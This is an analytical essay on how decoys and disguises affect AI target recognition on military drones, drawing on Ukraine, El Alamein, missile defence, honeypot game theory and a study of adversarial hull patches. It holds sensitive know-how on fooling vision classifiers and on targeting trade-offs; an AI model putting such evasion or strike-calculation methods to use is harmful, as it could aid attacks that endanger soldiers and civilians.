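Drones also serve as decoys. Maurin (2026) writes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that since 2024 Russia has sent unarmed drones along with its armed ones, with a lens on each decoy that gives it a similar radar echo. He cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars.

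### Mannequins beside the road

In November 2026, the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published footage of uniformed mannequins set up beside roads in occupied Ukraine to look like Russian anti-drone teams. Real teams guard the supply roads, where Ukraine had stepped up drone attacks on lorries and fuel tankers that spring. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026), the channel's analysts called the mannequins "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones".

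That motive is a guess, and the footage can't confirm it. A mannequin might equally fool a human pilot watching blurred video. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* relays a Moscow Times account and adds that there are no reliable data on whether the tactic works.

The scale is uncertain too. *Окупанти встановлюють біля доріг макети вогневих груп* (OBOZ.UA) reports that Russian forces have begun setting up mock teams on a mass scale, but the video it describes shows three vehicles along a short stretch of road, only one with a human figure.

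UNN describes photographs of pickup trucks with dummy crews and mock machine guns. If the pickups are real, a classifier that relies mainly on the vehicle's appearance is unlikely to distinguish them from crewed, armed trucks. Finding out whether the mannequins work would require counting the drones that struck them and separating those that selected their targets autonomously from those steered by a pilot.

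### Counting what the decoys drew

Russian footage shows a drone strike on what appeared to be an M270, an American-designed rocket launcher. According to Litnarovych, the launcher was an inflatable designed by Viktor Talanov. Such a video is good evidence that one decoy drew one weapon, but it does not show how many other decoys the Russians recognised and ignored.

By May 2025, Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and they claimed as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots against Russian attacks. The Modern War Institute article treats this gap as proof that the decoys succeed. Decoys probably explain part of it, but officials also exaggerate, and a strike can damage one launcher and leave the rest of a battery working. The article doesn't link any of the Russian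 claims to a particular decoy.

Ukraine keeps a much larger count. According to the office of the President of Ukraine, drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in one year, and the military has a recording of each strike. The published total doesn't separate decoys from real targets. If only 1% of the targets were decoys, about 8,200 of the recordings would show strikes on decoys.

Drone operators may strike a decoy they have already recognised, so even a deliberate strike does not prove that the decoy fooled anyone. *Без права на ошибку* (2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, describes a volunteer drone unit on the Dnipro that saves recognised decoys for target practice. New operators fly captured drones in search of Ukrainian soldiers, and if the battery runs low before they find any, they hit a decoy. A decoy maker who judges designs by how soon the enemy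 destroys them would count such a strike as a success.

### The defence ministry's claim

In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry explained how software guides its mid-range attack drones, which strike up to 200 kilometres behind the front. An operator controls the drone until it reaches a chosen map square. The onboard computer then takes over, searches the video for the outlines of particular types of equipment, marks a target and steers the dive.

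RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that modern networks are "trained to distinguish real combat equipment from decoys", for example by geometry, texture and engine heat. Konyk's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* and Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) report the same claim from the same ministry statement, so the three articles do not confirm each other. None gives an error rate, the number of decoys tested, the test conditions or an independent check.

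"Trained to distinguish" describes what the developers attempted, and training does not guarantee that they succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues trained fourteen successive digit-recognition networks to reject fooling pictures, and every network still accepted new fooling pictures.

Each of the three cues can fail. A good Leopard copy has the right outline, a distant camera may not resolve the texture, and heat can mislead because some decoys have heaters and parked tanks are cold. Measuring heat requires a thermal camera, but the reports mention only optical cameras and sensors.

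According to RBC-Ukraine, the ministry also said that Ukrainian forces had quadrupled their destruction of equipment and supply routes at this depth within a few months. This is weak evidence about decoys, because many of the campaign's targets were lorries and fuel tankers on main roads, where drones probably encountered few decoys. A classifier that accepted every decoy could have contributed to the same increase.

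### What independent accounts add

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers. Its report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, says AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for target recognition because they confuse both algorithms and operators.

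Both statements could be true if the software learns to recognize current decoys but then fails on new ones. CSIS reports that engineers frequently retrain their models on new battlefield data for this reason. Its account of target recognition gives no error rate for decoys before or after retraining, so it is unclear how much retraining helps.

The CSIS report describes ZIR, a module about the size of a bar of soap that locks on to targets from a kilometre away. Its makers trained it on open-source data, and the types of object it recognises include infantry, tanks, artillery and air-defence systems, along with civilian cars, minivans and lorries. CSIS does not mention a class for decoys or a threshold for rejecting them.

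In June 2025, a year before the ministry's statement, the Institute for the Study of War, another American think tank, judged that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets on their own and still relied on people. Ukrainian software may have improved a great deal in that year, but the assessment makes the later claim harder to accept without test results.

Russian claims are no easier to check. Lenta.ru's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку в зоне СВО оценили* (2026) relays a Telegram channel's claim that Russian drones can find Ukrainian equipment even under trees. That would be better detection, but a detector that finds more hidden tanks may also find more hidden decoys.

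Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a decoy company, also lacks evidence that decoys fool automated classifiers. He has a business reason to claim they do, but he calls their effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He hypothesizes that a new false signature will work best when the enemy first encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed examples of a decoy will label that decoy as fake.

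### What 70% detection leaves out

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence publishes one measure of its software's performance. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that the software detects 70% of all enemy targets in drone video and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. The ministry's *Smart weapons* instead describes the 70% as a share of the enemy equipment visible in the video, and adds that each detection takes 2.2 seconds.

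Neither page gives a false-acceptance rate, for decoys or for anything else, and without one the 70% reveals little about discrimination.

The 70% also depends on who decided which objects in the video were targets. Suppose annotators mark 100 targets, but 20 of them are decoys that fooled the annotators. One network finds 50 of the 80 real targets and accepts all 20 decoys, so it scores 70%. A second network is better in both respects, finding 60 of the real targets and rejecting every decoy, but it scores only 60%.

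It is also unclear how much software contributes to rejecting decoys. *Smart weapons* states that a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement. The ministry's page for defence companies also describes drones that enter an area, detect a target autonomously and act according to the mission's logic. If an operator confirms each target, a low rate of strikes on decoys might be due to the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link while searching for a target relies on its classifier alone to reject decoys.

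### How human operators decide

Rossiyskaya Gazeta gives the most detailed account of how people tell decoys from real equipment. Its reporter describes a screen with several possible targets. The operator knows that only two are real. The others are heat sources, a plywood and tarpaulin mock-up, and false radio emitters.

The operators look for several faint signs of a real position: footpaths worn around it, heat from its generator, the glint of a tablet screen in night-vision optics, and drones taking off from it. The unit strikes when these signs appear in the same place.

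This method relies on signs that people are using a position, and a decoy with the right shape and a heater would still lack most of them. The Patriot crews seem to have understood this, since they keep people around their decoys and move the equipment. An operator can also watch a place for days, whereas the classifier on an attack drone may see an object only during the final approach. A network trained on single frames could learn to detect a footpath, but it could not detect whether anyone had used it since the previous day.

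The article doesn't establish how often the operators are right. It is a newspaper profile of a unit whose commander had just received a medal, and it describes no mistakes. Operators may also never learn of some errors, because mistaking a decoy for a real howitzer looks to them like a success.

Poor video makes the task harder for both people and software. According to the Modern War Institute article, jamming and air defences have pushed both sides towards cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution cameras. A medium-fidelity decoy, which a drone at altitude can't distinguish from the real thing, is enough against these. Analysts can sometimes recognise the decoy from the strike footage, but by then it has delayed the enemy and given the real unit time to fire or move.

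Training cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. The two officers think medium-fidelity decoys would also help against an opponent with better sensors than Russia has in Ukraine, because jamming and limited processing capacity would still hinder it. They give no recognition rates for either case, and their argument is weaker against an opponent whose drones can fly close or carry good thermal cameras. CSIS describes a thermal camera on the American Skydio X10D drone that helps operators judge whether a vehicle was running recently.

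A decoy can be useful even if the operator suspects it is fake. Talanov argues that doubt slows decisions, particularly when crews keep moving the decoys. A classifier output of "tank, 55%" could cause the same delay.

### From combat footage to training data

Ukrainian units have a strong reason to film their strikes. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes a scheme in which they earn points for each soldier killed or piece of equipment destroyed, and can exchange them for new equipment. A drone pilot told NV, a Ukrainian news outlet, that a claim needs one recording from the attacking drone as it approaches and another from a second drone that shows the destruction.

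On 12 March 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train their own models on the country's battlefield data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). ArmyInform's *Ukraine Becomes the First in the World to Open Access for Training* (2026) quotes his description of millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. The platform, Avengers Labs, has about five million frames, most of them from Delta, the software Ukrainian forces use to share drone video and target positions.

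Companies train their models on the ministry's platform. DroneXL, citing The New York Times, reports that they cannot take the videos off it. This protects sensitive footage, but it may make it harder for an outside team to check the images for labelling errors.

According to CSIS, the developers of Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises aircraft by sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, and then update the sensors remotely. Updating a classifier for a new decoy would probably take longer, because a decoy is harder to notice than a drone overhead.

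### How the labels go wrong

In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026), a developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" says that labelling data, cleaning it and training are the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work. In his experience, good data and labels matter far more than a good model. He was talking about battlefield data in general, but decoys are especially hard to label because they are made to fool the people looking at them.

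No public description explains how Ukraine's annotators treat decoys or whether a verified strike determines the label in the training set. The likely errors follow from the way people collect the footage:

| What the drone filmed | Likely label | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| A decoy that someone recognised | Decoy, or left out | The network learns to reject this design, if the images stay in |
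| A decoy that a drone struck and nobody recognised | Destroyed howitzer | The network learns to accept the design |
| A decoy that nobody struck or recognised | Howitzer | The same |
| A wreck disguised as a working tank | Tank | The network learns to accept wrecks |

Together, the first three rows do more harm than random errors would, because people recognise bad decoys more often than good ones. The bad ones are labelled "decoy", while the best ones end up labelled "howitzer". A reject class trained on such data would learn to reject the decoys that were already failing to deceive people.

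Suppose the training set has 100 images of one howitzer decoy, which look much alike but differ slightly from images of the real gun. Annotators recognise 30 as decoys and label the other 70 "howitzer". Cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives each of these images a 70% probability of being a howitzer, so with a threshold of 50% it accepts all 100, including the 30 that the annotators caught. If they had caught 60, the probability would be 40% and the network would reject all 100.

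Training can therefore remove human errors or make them worse, depending on whether the annotators label most images of a given design correctly. The example assumes that the recognised decoys look like the others. If the annotators noticed a seam in those 30 images, the network could learn to use it to reject those decoys.

The points scheme may add to the problem, because a crew that notices splintered plywood in its own strike video would presumably lose the points for a howitzer by reporting it. The second recording helps counter this by letting a reviewer see whether the object burned like a vehicle or deflated.

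Strike footage could also help correct earlier labels. If a review shows that an object was a decoy, the developers can relabel it in every frame from before the strike. Those frames are the most valuable because they show what a convincing decoy looks like from a drone before it attacks. If nobody can tell whether an object was a decoy, labeling it "uncertain" would at least avoid training the network to classify a decoy as a howitzer.

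Euromaidan Press notes that Western countries, which have less combat footage, also use mock-up targets to develop recognition software. Any mock-up labeled "tank" in the training set trains the classifier to accept decoys.

One army's labels can also end up in another army's weapons. In August 2026, the UK government announced a deal that gives Britain access to the Avengers database, which includes daylight and infrared images. A defence source confirmed that Britain was considering using the data to identify targets (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). If Ukrainian annotators mistook a Russian decoy for a launcher, British software trained on their labels could make the same mistake, and a British test on images from the same database would count the error as a correct detection.

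## Real equipment made to look like a decoy or a civilian object

If annotators label every decoy correctly and the classifier learns to reject them all, the opponent can then hide a real howitzer by making it look like one of those decoys. Any kind of object that the classifier rejects can serve as a disguise, and the disguise is safer the more reliably the classifier rejects that kind of object.

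The simplest disguise copies a known decoy. A classifier trained to reject decoys has learned some cue that marks them, perhaps a visible seam or an unusually clean surface, and it may also reject a real howitzer with the same cue. A second disguise copies a civilian object, which works best against a classifier trained on many civilian hard negatives. A third makes the equipment look strange without copying anything, since a rule that rejects whatever looks unfamiliar will also reject a real target that looks strange enough.

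A network that relies on features every working tank must have is harder to fool with an added seam, but disguise can still fool it. A sheet of canvas may be enough to hide forty tonnes of steel from a camera, even though faking that steel would be expensive.

### Real guns in place of dummies

In October 1942 the British Eighth Army was preparing to attack at El Alamein in Egypt and wanted the Germans to expect the main attack further south than planned. According to History of War's *Operation Bertram*, the plan called for about 400 dummy tanks and 1,750 dummy vehicles and guns in the south. On 15 October the British set up dummy gun batteries near a depression called Munassib. After a few days they deliberately let the camouflage slip to show that the guns were dummies. Once the Germans had recognised this, the British replaced the dummies with real guns. Weapons and Warfare, a popular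 history site, gives much the same account and dates the swap to shortly after the offensive began.

The Germans' label was correct when they made it, but they had attached it to a place, and the objects there changed. Software that records the position of a confirmed decoy and skips that position on later flights would make the same mistake, however good its classifier was.

Further north, the British hid tanks under "sunshields", canvas canopies that looked like lorries from the air. They first filled the assembly area with real and dummy lorries, then replaced a lorry with a tank under a sunshield as each tank arrived. The Germans could see a large lorry park but couldn't see that its contents were changing. A program that compares successive images to find new arrivals would probably have missed the tanks too.

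The Eighth Army's notes on the deception survive, but their catalogue entry, The National Archives' *Western Desert deception, dummy Tomahawk aircraft*, mentions dummy pipelines and supply dumps and not the guns. A single episode is also weak evidence of how often such an exchange would work, and the observers in this one were people rather than software.

### Warheads inside balloons

Missile-defence researchers use the term anti-simulation for disguising a warhead as a decoy. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2000), an American advocacy group, devoted a chapter of a report to it. The Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System* gives an example in which the attacker puts a nuclear warhead inside a balloon of metal-coated plastic and releases it with dozens of empty balloons. The heavy balloon and the empty ones follow the same path because there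 is no air resistance in space.

Anti-simulation lowers the total variation between warheads and decoys by changing the warhead's images. Putting both objects in the same wrapper changes the decoy's images as well. A classifier trained on bare warheads and empty balloons could get a perfect score on new images of both and still be unable to find a warhead inside a balloon.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) considers what this means for the American system meant to stop North Korean missiles. The system's interceptors carry a "kill vehicle", which destroys a warhead by colliding with it. The kill vehicle compares the infrared signals it receives with stored information about how the warhead should look. Until the last few seconds, it sees every object as a point.

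The physicists note that the attacker could also vary the balloons, giving each object a different temperature, radar echo and way of moving, and could alter the warhead as well. Developers would then have neither a standard decoy nor a standard warhead to train on.

The system had 44 interceptors, and its operators would fire four or five at each object they could not rule out. That was enough for 8 to 11 objects, so a few dozen balloons would use up all the interceptors. Each interceptor cost about $70 million, so the operators would fire $280 million to $350 million worth at each balloon.

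Flight tests have not shown that the system can solve this problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Missile Defense Intercept Test Decoys* (2019) reports that in 1997 and 1998 kill vehicles flew past a group of objects to observe them and could not distinguish some of them from the mock warhead. Later tests used decoys that were easy to tell from the target. According to the American Physical Society, these were much brighter or dimmer, and the testers programmed the difference into the interceptor beforehand. As of 2021, no flight test of the system had included complex countermeasures. Its record of 11 hits in 20 intercept tests is therefore little evidence of how it would perform against disguised warheads.

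The defenders may also get no chance to collect training data. A country might have to fly its lookalike decoys to be sure they work, and others could watch those flights. But it could probably test a balloon around a warhead well enough indoors, out of sight.

There is little public evidence about real programmes, however. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* attributes the lack of detailed histories to secrecy and quotes the National Research Council, which called judging the effect of countermeasures "uncertain business". The Pentagon's testers conclude that the complete system can stop a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures. The physical argument for anti-simulation is strong, but nobody has observed the technique in an attack on this system.

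### When a rejected object is worth a shot

An army that suspects disguise has to decide whether to fire at objects its classifier has rejected. Suppose a shot costs 1 unit, destroying a real target is worth 20, every shot hits, and hitting a decoy does no harm beyond the wasted shot. If a share p of the rejected objects are real, the average gain from a shot is

20p − 1

This is positive when p is above 5%. At 3%, a hundred shots destroy three real targets worth 60 units, for a loss of 40. At 8%, they destroy eight worth 160, for a gain of 60. Ignoring everything the classifier rejects is therefore a mistake if more than 5% of it is real. If only half the shots hit, the break-even share rises to 10%.

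Even when the break-even share is low, the opponent can hide some real equipment among the rejected decoys. If the classifier has correctly rejected 190 decoys, the opponent can disguise 10 real guns as decoys before real guns make up 5% of the rejected group. With 1,900 decoys, it can disguise 100. Decoys that no longer fool the classifier are therefore still useful, because they make the rejected group too large to be worth attacking. A test that counts only accepted decoys would miss this effect.

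Inspecting a rejected object is usually better than firing at it without checking. Suppose an inspection takes a tenth of the resources of a shot and always reveals what an object is. If p is the share of rejected objects that are real targets, the average gain from inspecting and then firing only at real targets is 19p − 0.1, which is positive when p is above about 0.5%. Inspections also help estimate p. If an army inspects 59 rejected objects chosen at random and finds no real targets, it can be 95% confident that p is below 5%. The inspection must be able to identify disguised equipment, so it should use a different sensor or angle from the one that led to the rejection.

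Russia flies a high share of unarmed drones among its armed ones. Associated Press' *Operation False Target*, published in late 2024, cites a person familiar with the production who said one factory was building about 40 unarmed drones and 10 armed ones a day. Some of the unarmed drones are stuffed with foam or rags, but radar shows only a point with a speed, direction and altitude, according to Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman. A soldier who shoots the drones down said his unit finds out which kind it has hit only afterwards.

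If drones arrive in the proportions the factory builds them, 20% are armed. With the values used above, firing at every drone gains an average of 3 units per shot. Associated Press reports that Ukraine has to try to stop every drone, even knowing that most of a swarm is unarmed. The 20% is rough, because it comes from an anonymous source and describes production rather than launches. But a drone that reaches a block of flats may do damage worth far more than 20 shots, which would lower the break-even share of armed drones further.

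Here the decoys imitate the weapon, but once the two are indistinguishable, it does not matter which one the maker altered. Some of the unarmed drones also carry cameras that locate Ukraine's air defences, so even a drone correctly labelled "unarmed" may not be safe to ignore.

### Computers disguised as decoys

Computer-security researchers have studied the same incentive with game theory. Their decoys are honeypots, computers that exist only to be attacked so that the owner can watch how attackers work. Attackers avoid honeypots because they gain little from breaking into one and may reveal their methods. *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* (Rowe, Custy and Duong, 2007) therefore proposes making ordinary computers look like honeypots.

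In the paper's main example, an attacker needs 1 minute to survey a computer and 30 minutes to break into it. An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that the computer is a honeypot should move on to another if more than about 18 minutes of work remain. The disguise works best when it is rare. If 10% of computers are fake honeypots, checking for the disguise is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 26 seconds. If at least half are, attackers will usually gain by checking. An army that disguises too many of its guns as decoys gives its opponent a similar reason to inspect apparent decoys.

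Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, calculated when an attacker should attack everything. In their model, a computer's level of activity is the only signal of whether it is real. If all the computers show the same high activity, their result simplifies to attacking everything as long as the share of honeypots is at most

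(G − c) / (G + F)

where G is the gain from attacking a real computer, c the cost of an attack and F the extra harm that a honeypot does to the attacker. With G = 20, c = 1 and F close to 0, the limit is 95% honeypots, which is the 5% rule again. With F = 10, it is only 63%.

An attacker who falls for a honeypot loses a lot (a large F) because the honeypot records their methods, but one who fires at a plywood gun usually loses only the shot. Results about honeypots may therefore exaggerate how well decoys deter attacks on real guns. Xu and colleagues also assume that the work a real computer does fixes its behaviour, so their model covers the number of decoys but not the disguise of real equipment.

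In a model from *Deception by Design* (2015), an attacker who cannot recognise honeypots (decoy computers) gives up when about half the computers are honeypots. An attacker who can partly recognise them withdraws only when the share is larger. Similarly, a better target classifier may lead an opponent to put out more decoys.

It is less clear whether owners should also disguise their real computers. *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security* models both real computers disguised as fake ones and fake ones disguised as real, and discusses the benefits. *WiP* (2024) describes another game, by Pibil and colleagues, in which the owner can alter a feature of either a real or a fake machine. Deception gave the owner a small advantage when both changes cost the same. Lee et al. (2022), in *Do You Really Need to Disguise Normal Servers as Honeypots?*, found that honeypots helped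 defenders but that disguising regular servers did not increase their reward. They also say the disguise can make those servers more expensive to run.

Military disguises similarly limit what equipment can do while they are in use. A gun under a canopy cannot fire until the crew uncovers it, and a boat disguised as a fishing vessel cannot approach at full speed without arousing suspicion.

### Stripes, tyres and unfamiliar lorries

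In 2026, photographs showed Russian military vehicles painted in bold stripes during Ukraine's mid-range drone campaign against supply lorries. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the classifier's training images. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy agreed that patterns missing from those images would affect the detector. Neither expert cited a measurement of the effect, and the photographs don't show how the drones' software responded.

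The effect would depend on how the software handles unfamiliar objects. If stripes weaken the network's response, a classifier that rejects objects whose largest logit falls below a cut-off may reject the lorry, as it may reject a tank half hidden by trees. A classifier without a cut-off may still report the lorry. Rules for rejecting unfamiliar objects therefore help against new decoys but can also make unfamiliar paint a better disguise for real equipment.

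Humphreys pointed out that a person can easily see through this disguise, and few civilian lorries have zebra stripes. If the software sent unfamiliar objects to an analyst, the stripes would draw attention to the lorries. The paint helps mainly if the software discards whatever it does not recognise without alerting an analyst, or if the detector misses the lorry altogether.

Humphreys expected any one pattern to work only briefly. Developers would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain the classifier, and the Russians could then change the paint. A later photograph already showed a lorry with black and white swirls. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, said the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was adapting, but gave no details.

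Russian crews had earlier put tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on top. She gave no test results, but her remark is more direct than the experts' predictions about paint.

### Boats disguised as fishing craft

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), a Duke University study, cites confirmed attacks in which the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used remotely controlled fishing boats against merchant ships in the Red Sea. Some of the boats carried dummies that could make them look crewed. Real fishing boats sail the same coast every day. Small boats do not have to broadcast their identity, so a missing broadcast does not indicate an attack.

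Reifschneider first tested whether a patterned patch on the hull could defeat a detector using a shore camera. He trained three detectors on 25,262 images of vessels, including 261 of uncrewed attack boats, and used a program to design patches that made the detectors fail. The patches used colours that a printer could reproduce, but he only added them to images digitally.

When tested on the detector they were designed against, the patches hid 18% to 23% of the boats it would otherwise have found. They hid 18% to 29% from another detector in the same family, but only 5% to 8% from a detector of a different design. Each percentage comes from fewer than 40 images, so the smaller differences mean little.

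None of the 420 tested configurations turned a hostile label into a benign one. But they reused a few dozen images, so the result is less conclusive than 420 independent failures would be. If only 35 of those images counted as independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 8%. Shapira and colleagues, whom Reifschneider cites, used a similar method to make a detector label cars as buses in more than 90% of trials.

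Hiding a boat from the camera is also less useful to an attacker than disguising it as a fishing vessel. Radar still tracks the hidden boat, and a simple check can raise an alarm whenever radar detects something that the camera does not. The disguised boat causes no such alarm, because the camera system detects it and labels it as harmless.

### Checking how the boat moves

The rest of the Duke study assumes that the disguise has succeeded and tests whether the boat's movement gives it away. The procedure was:

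1. Take a week of position reports from vessels along the US coast in June 2023, and calculate how fast harmless vessels of each class travel and how fast they approach selected sites in ports.
2. Set limits that should flag about 5% of harmless encounters.
3. Take the recorded approach of a real vessel, and replace its last part with a simulated run at constant speed towards the site.
4. Give the boat a civilian label, and count how often the checks flag it between the start of the run and its arrival.

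One check uses the boat's speed and the other uses its closing speed, the rate at which its distance from the site shrinks. A motorboat crossing in front of a harbour at 20 knots may have a closing speed near zero. Harmless motorboats often travel fast but seldom head fast towards the site, so the limit for recreational craft could be much lower for closing speed (10.9 knots) than for speed (21.9 knots).

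The table covers boats labelled recreational that began a direct run within four nautical miles of the site.

| Check | False alarms, all traffic | Flagged at 10 knots | 15 knots | 20 knots | 30 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 2.8% | 11% | 12% | 12% | 96% |
| Closing speed | 4.3% | 27% | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| Either | 4.9% | 27% | 93% | 94% | 99% |

At 15 to 20 knots, the closing-speed check flagged 94% to 95% of the boats, while the speed check flagged only about 12%. Most of that 12% were boats whose recorded approach would have triggered an alarm even without a simulated attack. The same is true of the 27% flagged at 10 knots.

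The camera's label contributed little to these results. When Reifschneider replaced the separate limits for each class with a single limit for all vessels, closing-speed detection fell only from 94% to 91% at 15 knots and from 95% to 90% at 20 knots. The check depends mostly on how fast a vessel heads towards the site, so it is hard to defeat with paint or dummies.

An attacker can still avoid both limits by moving slowly or approaching at an angle. On one such simulated path, the two checks together flagged only 27% of the boats. Staying under the closing-speed limit takes at least 31 minutes from six nautical miles out, which gives patrols longer to notice the boat. But if the boat turns towards the site late, the alarm may come less than a minute before it arrives. A direct run that starts within one nautical mile also leaves no useful warning.

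The study had no field trial. Its simulated boats changed speed instantly and then held the new speed. It used ships' position reports in place of radar data, which left out boats that do not report and the errors that radar makes. Reifschneider also assumed that the system always matched each radar track to the right boat in the camera image. The study did not test the camera on disguised boats, so the results don't show how often the system would label one harmless.

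They are also weakest for fishing boats, the disguise that attackers have actually used. At each class's typical fast speed, the test included 104 runs by boats labelled recreational but only 8 by boats labelled fishing, and those 8 came from three recorded trips.

### The danger to real civilians

Together, the two checks flagged 4.9% of all harmless encounters but 12.3% of those with recreational craft. If a hundred such boats approached a port each day, the checks would flag about 12, or roughly 4,500 a year. With one real attack a year, nearly every alarm would be false. Reifschneider therefore recommends using the checks to decide which alerts to examine first, not to attack boats automatically.

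The response to an alarm matters as much as how often alarms are wrong. If a patrol boat investigates first, a mistake only delays a fishing trip, but a drone that dives at a lorry cannot undo its attack.

The 5% rule is dangerous if an army applies it to civilian disguises. In the earlier example, 10 of 200 identical pickups carried ammunition under a cover. That is exactly 5%, so under the rule, firing at all 200 breaks even, although 190 of them are civilian. This is because the rule counts only the wasted ammunition when a shot hits a non-target.

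If hitting a civilian vehicle does harm worth H shots, the break-even share becomes

(1 + H) / (20 + H)

With H = 20 the share is 53%, and with H = 100 it is 84%. Any value for H is crude, and the law of armed conflict forbids deliberate attacks on civilians regardless of the result. The formula still shows that a share of real targets high enough to justify firing at suspected decoys can be far too low to justify firing at apparent civilians.

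Retraining can cause the same harm unintentionally. If developers add images of disguised fishing boats labelled "target", the network may learn a real difference, such as a missing crew or an odd antenna. If the disguise is good, the images may contain no such difference, and the network will learn to give all fishing boats a higher target score. Real fishing crews can't change how they look, so they would still be at risk after the attacker switched to another disguise.

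De Cubber similarly warned RFE/RL that a classifier trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. Yet to recognise military vehicles under new paint, a classifier must generalise beyond its training images, and it may then label civilian vehicles as military too. The Ukrainian drone strikes took place on roads that civilians also use. Brave1's spokesman said that a human always authorises a strike, but this protects civilians only if that person has a clear enough view and enough time to overrule the software.

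A single reject class makes this harder to manage because it puts decoys, civilian vehicles and unfamiliar objects under one label. An army that starts to distrust the label will distrust it for all three. With separate outputs, the army could fire at some suspected decoys, send unfamiliar objects to an analyst, and require positive evidence of military use before attacking anything that looks civilian. The outputs would be least reliable at separating decoys from civilian vehicles when an object could be either, such as an ordinary pickup with a mock gun on the back.
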